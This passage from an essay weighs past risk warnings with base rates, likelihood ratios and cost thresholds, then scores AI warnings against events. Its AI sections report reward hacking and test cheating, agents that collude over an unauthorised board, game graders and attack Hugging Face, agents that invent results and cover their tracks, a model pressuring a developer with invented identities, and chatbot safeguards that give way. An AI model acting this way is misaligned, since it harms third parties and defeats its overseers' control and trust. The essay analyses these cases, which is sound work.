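Most of the chapter's seven lessons are about limiting the damage from a wrong decision. Hansen and Tickner advise officials to make disagreement among experts public, compare several courses of action, take special care with very large measures, and plan to reconsider. They also say more research could not have prevented any of the four false positives. That seems right for saccharin, where the explanation took more than 20 years. It is too pessimistic about swine flu, because officials had reassuring evidence months before the first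 public vaccinations and chose to go ahead.

### Experts who were right and ignored

In "Warnings" (2017), R.P. Eddy and Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, studied experts who had predicted disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident but whose warnings nobody in power heeded. They call these experts Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth. In Big Think's summary, a Cassandra is always an expert with strong data whom other experts dismiss.

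Clarke and Eddy built the Cassandra Coefficient from these cases. As they explain in *Cultivating Cassandras* in The Pennsylvania Gazette, it covers the person making the prediction, the nature of the issue, the decision-makers and the critics. The four parts contain 24 factors, according to IBM, and the user scores each as high, medium, low or absent. One factor is "first occurrence syndrome", people's difficulty believing in something that has never happened before.

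Much of this helps predict whether people will ignore a warning, which is a different question from whether the warning is true. People find unprecedented disasters hard to believe, but most imaginable unprecedented disasters don't happen, so disbelief is often correct.

Clarke and Eddy's method of choosing cases makes the problem worse. Suppose that 100 experts have impressive data and unconvinced colleagues, and that ten of them are right. A book about those ten would report that they all had both features, but so did the 90 who were wrong. A reader who trusted every expert with these features would be wrong nine times out of ten. To find a useful sign, Clarke and Eddy would also have needed to study ignored experts whose disasters never came.

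Clarke does offer one test of whether a warning is true. He told an MIT audience that real Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong, according to MIT News. This is a good sign when other experts can test the claim, as they could with Molina and Rowland's theory of ozone loss, but a poor guide to claims that nobody could test, such as Eric Drexler's about assemblers.

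In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor thinks Clarke and Eddy chose which current warnings to investigate better than most people would, but doubts that they managed to explain how they did it. Some of those choices will take a long time to check. For example, one of their experts is the climate scientist James Hansen, who thinks seas could rise by 5 to 9 metres in as little as 50 years.

### The signs tested on past cases

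The histories of asbestos, ozone, mobile phones and the other cases allow a rough test of more specific signs. This test has the same weakness as Mazur's coding, because all the outcomes are already known.

| Sign | Where it was a good guide | Where it misled | How much it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can explain how the harm comes about | CFCs: a chain of known reactions | Ehrlich's famines had a clear mechanism; Carson didn't know why birds were failing to breed | A lot if people can test each step, little if the story is merely plausible |
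| Other researchers get the same result | Asbestos and cancer, in Britain and then South Africa | Phones: two sets of studies relied on patients' memories | A lot, unless the studies share an error |
| More exposure goes with more harm | Asbestosis: no cases below four years' service, 66 percent after 20 years | Phones: risk seemed to rise among people who reported the most calls | A lot if the rise is steep and the exposure is well measured |
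| Different kinds of evidence agree | Lead: polar ice, ancient bodies and children's teeth | Phones: heavy users and male rats | Probably the best sign, but rare at the start |
| A test is possible soon | CFCs: balloon measurements within about two years | Asbestos: the cancers took decades to appear | Passing the test helps a lot; being testable doesn't make a claim true |
| Those who warn have little to gain | Asbestos: a factory inspector | PFAS: the lawyers had much to gain and were right | Little |
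| Those who reassure profit from the product | Leaded petrol | GM food: the seed firms' reassurances have held up | A reason to discount the reassurance, not evidence of harm |

People overrate a plausible mechanism more often than any other sign of a true warning. Ehrlich could explain exactly why a growing population would starve, and the grey goo scenario followed from simple arithmetic, but both arguments were weakest at a step nobody had checked. Molina and Rowland's mechanism deserved more trust because scientists could check its steps. The absence of a mechanism isn't decisive either, and it was not a good reason for the British government to delay protecting asbestos workers.

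A dose-response relation can mislead when people extrapolate it too far. The Globalist's *Risk and Precaution* reports that the cell growth behind saccharin's tumours in rats does not happen at the lower doses typical of people's diets. The tumours were therefore evidence about enormous doses, not the small ones that the label on the packet concerned.

Replication takes time, but later results are often more informative than the first. Early studies linked living near power lines to leukaemia in children and brain cancer in adults, and Congress funded a $50 million research programme to investigate. According to the publisher's summary of Mazur's book, research doesn't support the claim that power lines cause a noticeable increase in leukaemia. The association between phones and brain tumours also faded when researchers used records instead of patients' memories. With lead, however, better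 measurements revealed harm that Robert Kehoe's comparisons had hidden.

One useful sign is whether a suspected danger looks larger or smaller as the studies improve. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reviews a book built on this contrast. Two of the book's case studies are about tiny environmental exposures that attracted plenty of money and public attention while research made little progress. The other two are about stubborn health problems whose causes scientists found through rigorous work. But a lack of progress counts against a warning only if people have been studying the danger. The evidence on asbestos hardly advanced between 1898 and 1928 because nobody did a proper study.

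A speaker's interests are the hardest sign to use. Some industries have worked to manufacture doubt, as tobacco companies did about second-hand smoke, according to the European Environment Agency. Hansen and Tickner suspect that such campaigns explain why critics have called so many sound regulations false positives, since some companies send out experts to deny a risk whether or not it is real. If so, these denials aren't evidence either way, because the companies would deny true and false warnings alike.

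### Turning a sign into a probability

A likelihood ratio expresses this idea as a number. It states how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A denial that a company would issue in any case has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it changes nothing. Any other evidence shifts the odds in the same way as survival did for Russell's forecast:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

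Mazur's totals give starting odds of 18:13, or 58 percent, that a warning was true. Updating these odds for a warning from ordinary research requires the likelihood ratio, which is the share of true warnings that came from ordinary research divided by the share of false warnings that did. Warnings from ordinary research were true about twice as often as those from the other kind of source, but this compares the share of each source's warnings that were true. It is not the likelihood ratio, so doubling the odds to 36:13, or 73 percent, would be a mistake.

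Two ways of dividing the 31 cases, invented for illustration, show the difference. Both fit Mazur's totals and his statement that one kind of source was right more than twice as often as the other.

| | Invented split A | Invented split B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from ordinary research | 13 true, 3 false | 16 true, 8 false |
| Warnings from officials and campaigners | 5 true, 10 false | 2 true, 5 false |
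| Share true, by source | 81% and 33% | 67% and 29% |
| Likelihood ratio for ordinary research | (13/18) ÷ (3/13) = 3.1 | (16/18) ÷ (8/13) = 1.4 |
| Odds after, starting from 18:13 | 13:3, or 81% | 2:1, or 67% |

The sign is fairly strong in split A but weak in split B, because most of the false alarms in split B also came from ordinary research. Even in split A, the sample is so small that the 95 percent confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 1.1, which is almost useless, to 8.8.

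The last row of the table only reproduces the share of warnings from ordinary research that were true, because the starting odds come from the same 31 cases. The likelihood ratio is useful when the starting odds are different. Suppose someone thinks that only 5 percent of warnings of a certain kind are true, which is odds of 1:19. If such a warning comes from ordinary research, the probability that it is true rises to 14 percent with the ratio from split A and to 7 percent with the ratio from split B, so it is still probably false.

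The likelihood ratios of several signs can also be multiplied together, but only if each sign adds something new. Suppose replication has a likelihood ratio of 3. It would raise the odds in split A from 13:3 to 13:1, and the probability from 81 to 93 percent. But if the second study shared the first one's flaws and was bound to agree with it, the probability should stay at 81 percent. Someone who multiplies the ratios of seven overlapping signs from a checklist can become almost certain from only one or two facts.

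### How probable a danger has to be before acting

Even an accurate probability doesn't settle what to do. Suppose that a measure costs C and fully prevents a loss of L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Doing nothing costs pL on average, and taking the measure costs C. The measure is therefore worth taking when pL is greater than C, or:

p > C/L

A precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss it prevents is worth taking against a danger with a probability of 2 percent, even though the danger will probably never appear. About 75 percent of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). A warning counts as true if a tornado forms anywhere in the area, so the risk to any one house is much lower than 25 percent. But if half an hour in the basement costs a family $10 worth of time, and being upstairs when a tornado hits the house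 would cost them $100,000 on average, they should go down whenever the risk is above one in 10,000.

Few measures prevent the whole loss. If a measure prevents only a share e of it, the threshold rises to C/(eL). If the swine flu vaccine would have prevented half the economic loss from a pandemic like the one in 1968, the threshold was about 7 percent, counting only money. That is within the 2 to 20 percent range that most of the government's advisers privately had in mind. Counting the lives at stake would lower the threshold.

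People don't seem to weigh false alarms and missed dangers this way by instinct. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) ran an experiment on how much people would pay for warning signals of differing accuracy. Participants gave too little weight to the cost of false alarms when the danger was unlikely, and to the cost of missed dangers when it was likely. A rule of thumb that treats both errors as the same fitted the results best.

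### Where the rule breaks down

Under the rule, a large enough loss justifies action at almost any probability. If grey goo would cost the world $1,000 trillion, spending $1 billion to prevent it would be worthwhile at a probability of one in a million. Nobody could say whether the probability was one in a million or one in a billion, and a record of 31 or 88 past alarms can't distinguish between them. Somebody who wants more money can therefore always justify it by describing a bigger disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

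Some small probabilities still deserve attention. Insurers cover house fires because they have records of how often houses burn. An estimate is unreliable when its only support is that nobody can prove the probability is zero.

The simple rule also assumes that the only choices are to act now or never. Suppose a danger has a probability of 30 percent, would cost 100, and can be prevented for 20. The rule favours acting, because the probability is above the threshold of 20 percent. But if a year of research would settle whether the danger is real, and the delay would add only 5 to the cost of prevention if it is, then waiting costs 0.3 × 25, or 7.5 on average. That is much better than spending 20 today, especially if the measure is hard to undo, as vaccination is. If the delay would instead add 60, waiting costs 24 on average and it is better to act at once. The same argument favoured storing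 the swine flu vaccine, provided that clinics could deliver it quickly, but acting early on CFCs, because they stay in the air for decades. The biologists' pause of 1974 was attractive because it gave time for research and was easy to end.

A large enough cost causes another problem, because the rule counts every dollar equally, whoever loses it. A measure that would bankrupt a town isn't a thousand times as bad as one that costs each family a small sum. Often one group pays the cost, C, and another would suffer the loss, L. The Ethyl Corporation would have paid much of the cost of keeping lead out of petrol, and children who had no say would have benefited.

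Remedies can also create dangers, which belong in C. The swine flu vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people. Vaccinating 200 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases, and about 110 deaths if the same proportion died as among the first 107 reported cases. A vaccine that halved the death toll of a pandemic like that of 1968 would have saved about 16,500 lives. On deaths alone, the vaccine was worth giving if the chance of such a pandemic was above roughly 0.7 percent. Officials couldn't have done this calculation in advance because they didn't know about the side effect.

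*The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* describes two experiments on electromagnetic fields in which precautionary measures meant to calm people appeared to make them more worried. The researchers wanted more experiments before anyone based policy on the result.

Rejecting a technology also has a cost, which is easy to overlook. Hansen and Tickner cite a US Department of Agriculture estimate that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. They reply that cleaner farms and factories could prevent the illnesses that irradiation would prevent. Wrongly rejecting irradiation would then cost less, but only if farms and factories did become cleaner, and Hansen and Tickner themselves describe poor hygiene in food production as widely documented.

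## What earlier warnings about AI predicted and what has happened

Nobody yet knows how most warnings about AI will turn out, but some are old enough to check. Warnings about AI often predict both a catastrophe and a precursor, a smaller failure that people can observe early and that is supposed to foreshadow the catastrophe. A program that cheats on a test is a precursor, and humanity permanently losing control of its machines is a catastrophe. The two predictions need separate scores because a precursor can appear without the catastrophe following, as when a new flu virus appeared at Fort Dix in 1976 without causing a pandemic.

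On the five claims that make up a full warning, the main warnings about AI stood like this in late 2026:

| Warning | The harm exists | How it comes about | How large it is | When it comes | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems exploit flaws in their goals (2016) | Right | Largely right | No figure given | Right that it would grow with ability | Isolating the systems helped too little |
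| GPT-2 would spread fake text (2019) | Hardly any found | Right for later models | Too high | Too soon | Staged release cost little |
| AI fakes would distort the 2024 elections | Right for a few fakes | Right, but most fakes fooled few people | Far too high | Wrong for 2024 | Unclear |
| Chatbots help novices make biological weapons | Unproven | No clear effect in one trial | Unknown | Open | Untested |
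| AI destroys jobs | Possible for young workers | Disputed | Too high so far | Several forecasts too soon | Untested |
| AI kills or permanently disempowers everyone | Untested | Some precursors seen | Untested | Mostly open | Untested |

### Turing, Wiener and Good

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) traces the scientific warnings back to three men. One of them, the mathematician Alan Turing, said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He gave no date for this, but a year earlier he had made a milder forecast that in about 50 years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30 percent of the time after five minutes of typed conversation. In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took the program GPT-4 for a human in 54 percent of such conversations, so Turing was right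 about the ability but roughly 25 years too early.

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine could do harm without ill will, because it would pursue the purpose its makers had put into it, which might not be the one they wanted. He imagined a machine trained on war games that won on points and sacrificed the country it was defending.

A few years later, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and that repeating this process would leave people far behind. He thought someone would probably build the first such machine in the 20th century. No one did, but a first step in that process now exists. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who resigned from OpenAI, told the US Senate that AI writes almost all the code at the leading AI companies. People still direct that work,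 so it is not the runaway process Good described.

### The forecast of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned Wiener's argument into something engineers could test. The researchers wrote that talk of superintelligent machines tended to become speculative, and they focused on accidents that could happen with ordinary methods. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designer didn't intend. In their example, an office robot earns points when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes. They expected reward hacking to become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grew more complex.

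Joar Skalse and colleagues later made the idea exact. A score is hackable if there are two behaviours, A and B, for which:

score(B) > score(A), but true value(B) < true value(A)

Suppose the robot gets one point for each of ten messes that it no longer sees. It would score 9 by cleaning nine of them, but 10 by turning off its camera and cleaning nothing. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can choose among all possible behaviours, including random ones, nearly every imperfect score is hackable, meaning that some change in behaviour raises the score while making the real result worse. The proof doesn't show that a system will find such a change.

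Systems did find such solutions. In late 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, which scored more than finishing the race. The following year, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it looked to human judges as if it were grasping the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical introduction, cites a catalogue of dozens of real cases and describes reward hacking as an everyday practical issue.

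The catalogue confirms that the problem exists but can't show that it has become more common, because nobody counted the systems that behaved well. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, published actual rates in 2025. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30 percent) at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7 percent) at another. One likely reason is that o3 could read the scoring code in the first set. Because rates vary this much between tasks, a single figure for how often AI cheats would mean little. The claim that cheating has become more common is based instead on how widespread and serious the cases are.

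### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that METR's investigators found about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had discovered an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

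The agents were trying to do well on the test. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that some of the problems were impossible, that the agents looked for ways to trick the automatic grader, and that the attack became part of that search. OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company attributes the attack to models resorting to "misaligned strategies" on hard tasks, and ranks it as the most severe case it has found.

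This is close to what the 2016 paper predicted, though the mechanism isn't fully established. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio suggested that earlier training had rewarded successful cheating because the grading program didn't detect it. Outsiders would need access to the training to check this hypothesis.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account, but OpenAI set the terms and restricted the inquiry to a single week, as The Indian Express reports in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they used AI models to analyse it, including one that had taken part. METR's chief scientist found that the AI analysis tended to accept the rogue agents' reasoning.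 If so, the report may be too favourable to the agents.

### Other incidents in 2026

Before the break-in, METR had documented 44 cases at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes inventing results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's summary, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Jungco (2026) reports in *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests* that British testers recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents and rated two of them critical. Those two took months to discover or disclose, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

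Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its model Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a real software developer during one of the British tests. The company found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack once it had begun, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had warned with colleagues ten years earlier that a system that finds an easy route to a high score would be unlikely to stop.

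Other counts are much higher. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Inc. Russia reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging at least 80 incidents. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and objects that the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem.

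These counts overlap and use different definitions, and none includes the number of runs in which agents behaved properly. They also rose after companies began to search old records, much as diagnoses of harmless brain tumours rose when doctors ordered more scans. They show that the behaviour occurs at several companies, but not how fast it is increasing.

### What the incidents confirm

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long warned about AI, wrote after METR's report that the Hugging Face hack was "exactly what has been predicted" (thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, felt it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover when she compared it with the incidents of six months earlier.

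As a precursor, the incident strongly supports the warnings. The agents pursued a score in a way their makers hadn't intended, cooperated without permission and harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. Some sceptics had treated such behaviour as science fiction. But nobody knows what steps remain or how hard they would be, so Cotra's "halfway" isn't a measurement. The agents' known aim was to beat a test, and OpenAI regained control. The harm was real but very far from the loss of a civilisation. Hugging Face's security staff spent two weeks on the consequences, according to the lawsuit as summarised in Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

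Some critics of the industry blame poor security instead of rebellious machines, but both explanations can be true. Flawed goals may explain why the agents tried to get out, and poor security may explain why they succeeded. The 2016 paper had listed isolation as one remedy for reward hacking but cautioned that it wouldn't catch everything.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell considers the episode a "significant loss of control", according to the Hindustan Times article of that name. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control temporarily, but the catastrophe in the warnings is a loss of control that people can't reverse.

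The incidents have also made false alarms more likely. In November 2026, after computer failures at Microsoft, an airline, a bank and the US aviation authority, the Homeland Security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary technical causes, including a router installation and a software bug.

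### GPT-2 and the elections of 2024

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing in fluent prose, and held back the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI said only that it wasn't sure this was the right decision, but many news outlets ran headlines calling the program too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full version in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

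OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 by nine months because it feared people would use the model to produce a flood of fake text. That flood didn't come from GPT-2, but the kind of misuse the company feared did appear later. By May 2024 OpenAI had found five covert propaganda campaigns using its newer models, though none seemed to have gained a much larger audience by doing so. The delay had few drawbacks and was easy to reverse, so it is hard to call it a mistake.

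The warning about elections was bolder. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information, which they expected AI to make worse, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the primary. Few comparable cases followed. The Alan Turing Institute in London identified 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during that year's British, French and European elections, and found no clear evidence that they changed a result.

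The claim that AI fakes would swamp the elections of 2024 was a false alarm. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked at 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and judged that half of them weren't meant to deceive anyone. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. Small effects on voters could still have gone unnoticed, because such influence is hard to detect.

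That may not hold for later elections. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in late 2025, conversations with a chatbot moved people's support for a candidate by several points on a 100-point scale, and by about ten points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and a campaign would first have to persuade ordinary voters to do the same.

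### Help for novices in biology

In July 2023 Dario Amodei told the Senate that within two or three years AI might supply the steps most people are missing to make a biological weapon. He presented this as a substantial risk. The three-year period ended in July 2026.

The best direct test of whether chatbots help novices with the laboratory work of making a virus is a trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks similar to those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and chatbots from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. In the chatbot group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

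Those percentages amount to about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if chatbots had doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of showing a statistically significant difference. The chatbot group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that chatbots of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. It can't rule out a moderate effect, and it didn't test the stronger models of 2026 or people with some training.

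Information alone is easier to obtain. In tests by the US Government Accountability Office, four leading chatbots at first refused to help plan attacks but eventually gave potentially harmful answers, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. OpenAI replied that the office had used an older version of ChatGPT. The tests show that safeguards can fail, but they don't show whether a reader could carry out the plans, which the laboratory trial examined.

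### Jobs

Predictions that computers would cause mass unemployment had failed after 1964, and some newer ones have failed too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because computers would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, and American training programmes have been offering record numbers of places. Computers became good at many of the tests Hinton had in mind, but reading scans is only part of the job, and hospitals wanted more scans.

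The strongest evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed American payroll records and reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

Other studies have found smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had practically no effect on pay or hours up to 2024. Researchers at Yale found no unusual disruption in the American mix of occupations in the first 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. These results are compatible with the payroll study, because a fall in hiring among the young hardly shows in figures for all workers. But rising interest rates and cutbacks at technology firms that had hired too many people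 also hurt young people in exposed jobs, many of them programmers, so it is still uncertain how much of the gap is due to AI.

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in one to five years. That warning can't be judged before 2030.

### The reassurances

People who expected AI to stall have done worse than most of those who issued warnings about it. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He was right that deep learning systems would keep making things up, and he can also point out that newer models do more than learn from ever larger amounts of text. But progress continued, with ChatGPT coming out eight months after the essay and AI systems reaching the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

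Professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025. Their typical answer was 2.3 percent, while AI specialists said 8.6 percent. In 2026 the institute again found that its median expert seemed to be underestimating progress substantially. Errors in forecasting AI's performance on tests don't show that the same people were wrong about its danger, but underestimating what AI can do probably weakens reassurances based on its limits.

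In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more careful reassurance. They accept that AI is improving but argue that its effects will spread over decades because organisations change slowly. The employment figures fit that so far. They also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Soon afterwards, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran an experiment in which a chatbot was better than human persuaders at talking people into wrong quiz answers, which cost those people money. The human persuaders had a cash incentive but no special training, so the result counts against the prediction but doesn't settle it.

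Narayanan and Kapoor expected ordinary computer security methods, such as monitoring and restricted access, to keep AI under control. The events of 2026 are mixed evidence on this. The failures came to light before they had done catastrophic damage, and OpenAI says the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the attack. But it hadn't applied those guardrails to the test, and its agents broke through the barriers it did use. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents reaching the internet. Ordinary security methods can protect people only if companies under pressure still use them and act on the warnings.

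### Forecasts with dates

The most detailed warning with specific dates is "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and speeds up its own development, and in one of two endings it kills nearly everyone. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, AI would overtake the best programmers about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

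The forecast was therefore too fast, but much more accurate than the forecasts of a stall. That assessment came from the group that made the forecast, and it covered only the early, undramatic part of the story. Kokotajlo now gives about a 50 percent chance that AI companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that in six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. This is a claim about capability, so a year without a takeover wouldn't refute it unless tests also showed that swarms lacked the ability.

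No event has yet tested a claim that AI will cause human extinction. Hinton said in 2023 that machines might surpass people in 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* describes a September 2026 letter in which a senator cited three Anthropic researchers who saw a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Humanity's survival until 2036 would be even weaker evidence against a 10 percent estimate than its survival until 2000 was against Russell's odds.

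## What the record of past alarms implies for AI risk

No event has tested the claim that AI could kill everyone, so both sides look for evidence in the history of other technologies. Sceptics point out that people have predicted the end of civilisation many times and it has not happened.

### The argument from failed doomsdays

In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) cites Russell's odds on human survival and Ehrlich's predicted famines, along with two other failed forecasts. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, forecast that 75 percent of animal species would be extinct before 2000. In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, leading to war, starvation and possibly human extinction. Bailey was answering an open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for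 at least six months. He thinks the letter demanded foresight that people don't have, and that they learn about new technologies by trial and error.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics". He considers nuclear war the only technological danger that ever threatened humanity's existence, and thinks it became the model for all the imaginary catastrophes since.

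Lists like these show that confident predictions have often been wrong, but not why. Ben Landau-Taylor's version of the argument, in Palladium, is the strongest because it offers an explanation. He finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation until the First World War. The fear was widespread afterwards, and in 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Fears of fallout, overpopulation, pollution and lethal global warming followed.

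Landau-Taylor thinks these fears develop in much the same way, and that the unjustified step is always from saying a disaster is possible to saying it will happen soon. Researchers first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then sketch how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions but stating their caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After 20 or 30 years the public loses interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument.

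Suppose Landau-Taylor is right that Western societies produce a popular doomsday prediction every few decades whatever the facts. A popular fear of AI would then be about as likely if AI were harmless as if it were deadly, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. That is a good reason to ignore the public mood, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. Landau-Taylor more or less accepts this, since he says we should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

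### Replies to the argument

The blogger Scott Alexander answered a cruder version on Astral Codex Ten in 2024, in a post called *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument*. The argument was that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out fine, and so AI will too. Alexander replied that people had also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone using false alarms as a rule of thumb would have to show that they are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubted that anyone had done so or could. He also compared the argument to a partisan's remark that Russia has good tanks, which is almost no evidence about who will win a war if the partisan went looking for facts in Russia's favour.

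He admits that his own side does the same thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of one. This example shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, which few people dispute.

Some of the warnings that sceptics cite as failures were also at least partly right. Lewis mentions a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, and answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million. That figure counts only reported deaths, and the WHO estimates about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit foresaw a pandemic within about a year of its arrival and was perhaps not far off on the death toll. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation, but the war came, bombers destroyed cities, and by Landau-Taylor's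 own figure about 7 percent of Europe's population died.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a better rule, that most threats don't come true if the people describing them stand to gain from being believed. This works well against a stranger selling lightning rods, but many of the people warning about AI also build it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By contrast, the makers of leaded petrol and CFCs had insisted that their products were safe.

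### Three reference classes

Whether the record counts against AI warnings depends on which past warnings one compares them with.

| Reference class | What somebody has counted | Share that came true | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health warnings | Mazur's 31 public controversies | 58% (interval 41 to 74%) | Any real harm counts, whatever its size |
| Predictions of collapse | 48 climate forecasts whose dates had passed by the end of 2020 | 0% (upper limit about 6%) | Many forecasts repeat one another |
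| Warnings by a field's own leading researchers | Nothing | No rate | Only a few remembered cases |

Mazur scored a warning as true if the hazard turned out to be real, and most real hazards harm a small part of the population. The 58 percent therefore applies to the claim that AI does some serious harm, for which the break-in at Hugging Face is already evidence, and is not a prior for extinction. A claim that AI will kill everyone also has to be right about the size of the harm, which is what the campaigners against acid rain got most wrong. Nobody has measured how often a true health warning turned out to be as bad as its most frightening version, but the rate must be far below 58 percent.

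Rode and Fischbeck's *Apocalypse now?* (2021) is the closest thing to a count of doomsday predictions. It covers 79 predictions, dating back to 1970, that climate change would bring catastrophe. According to their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), 48 of the predictions had passed their dates, and all 48 were wrong. Forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and later ones put it 21 years away.

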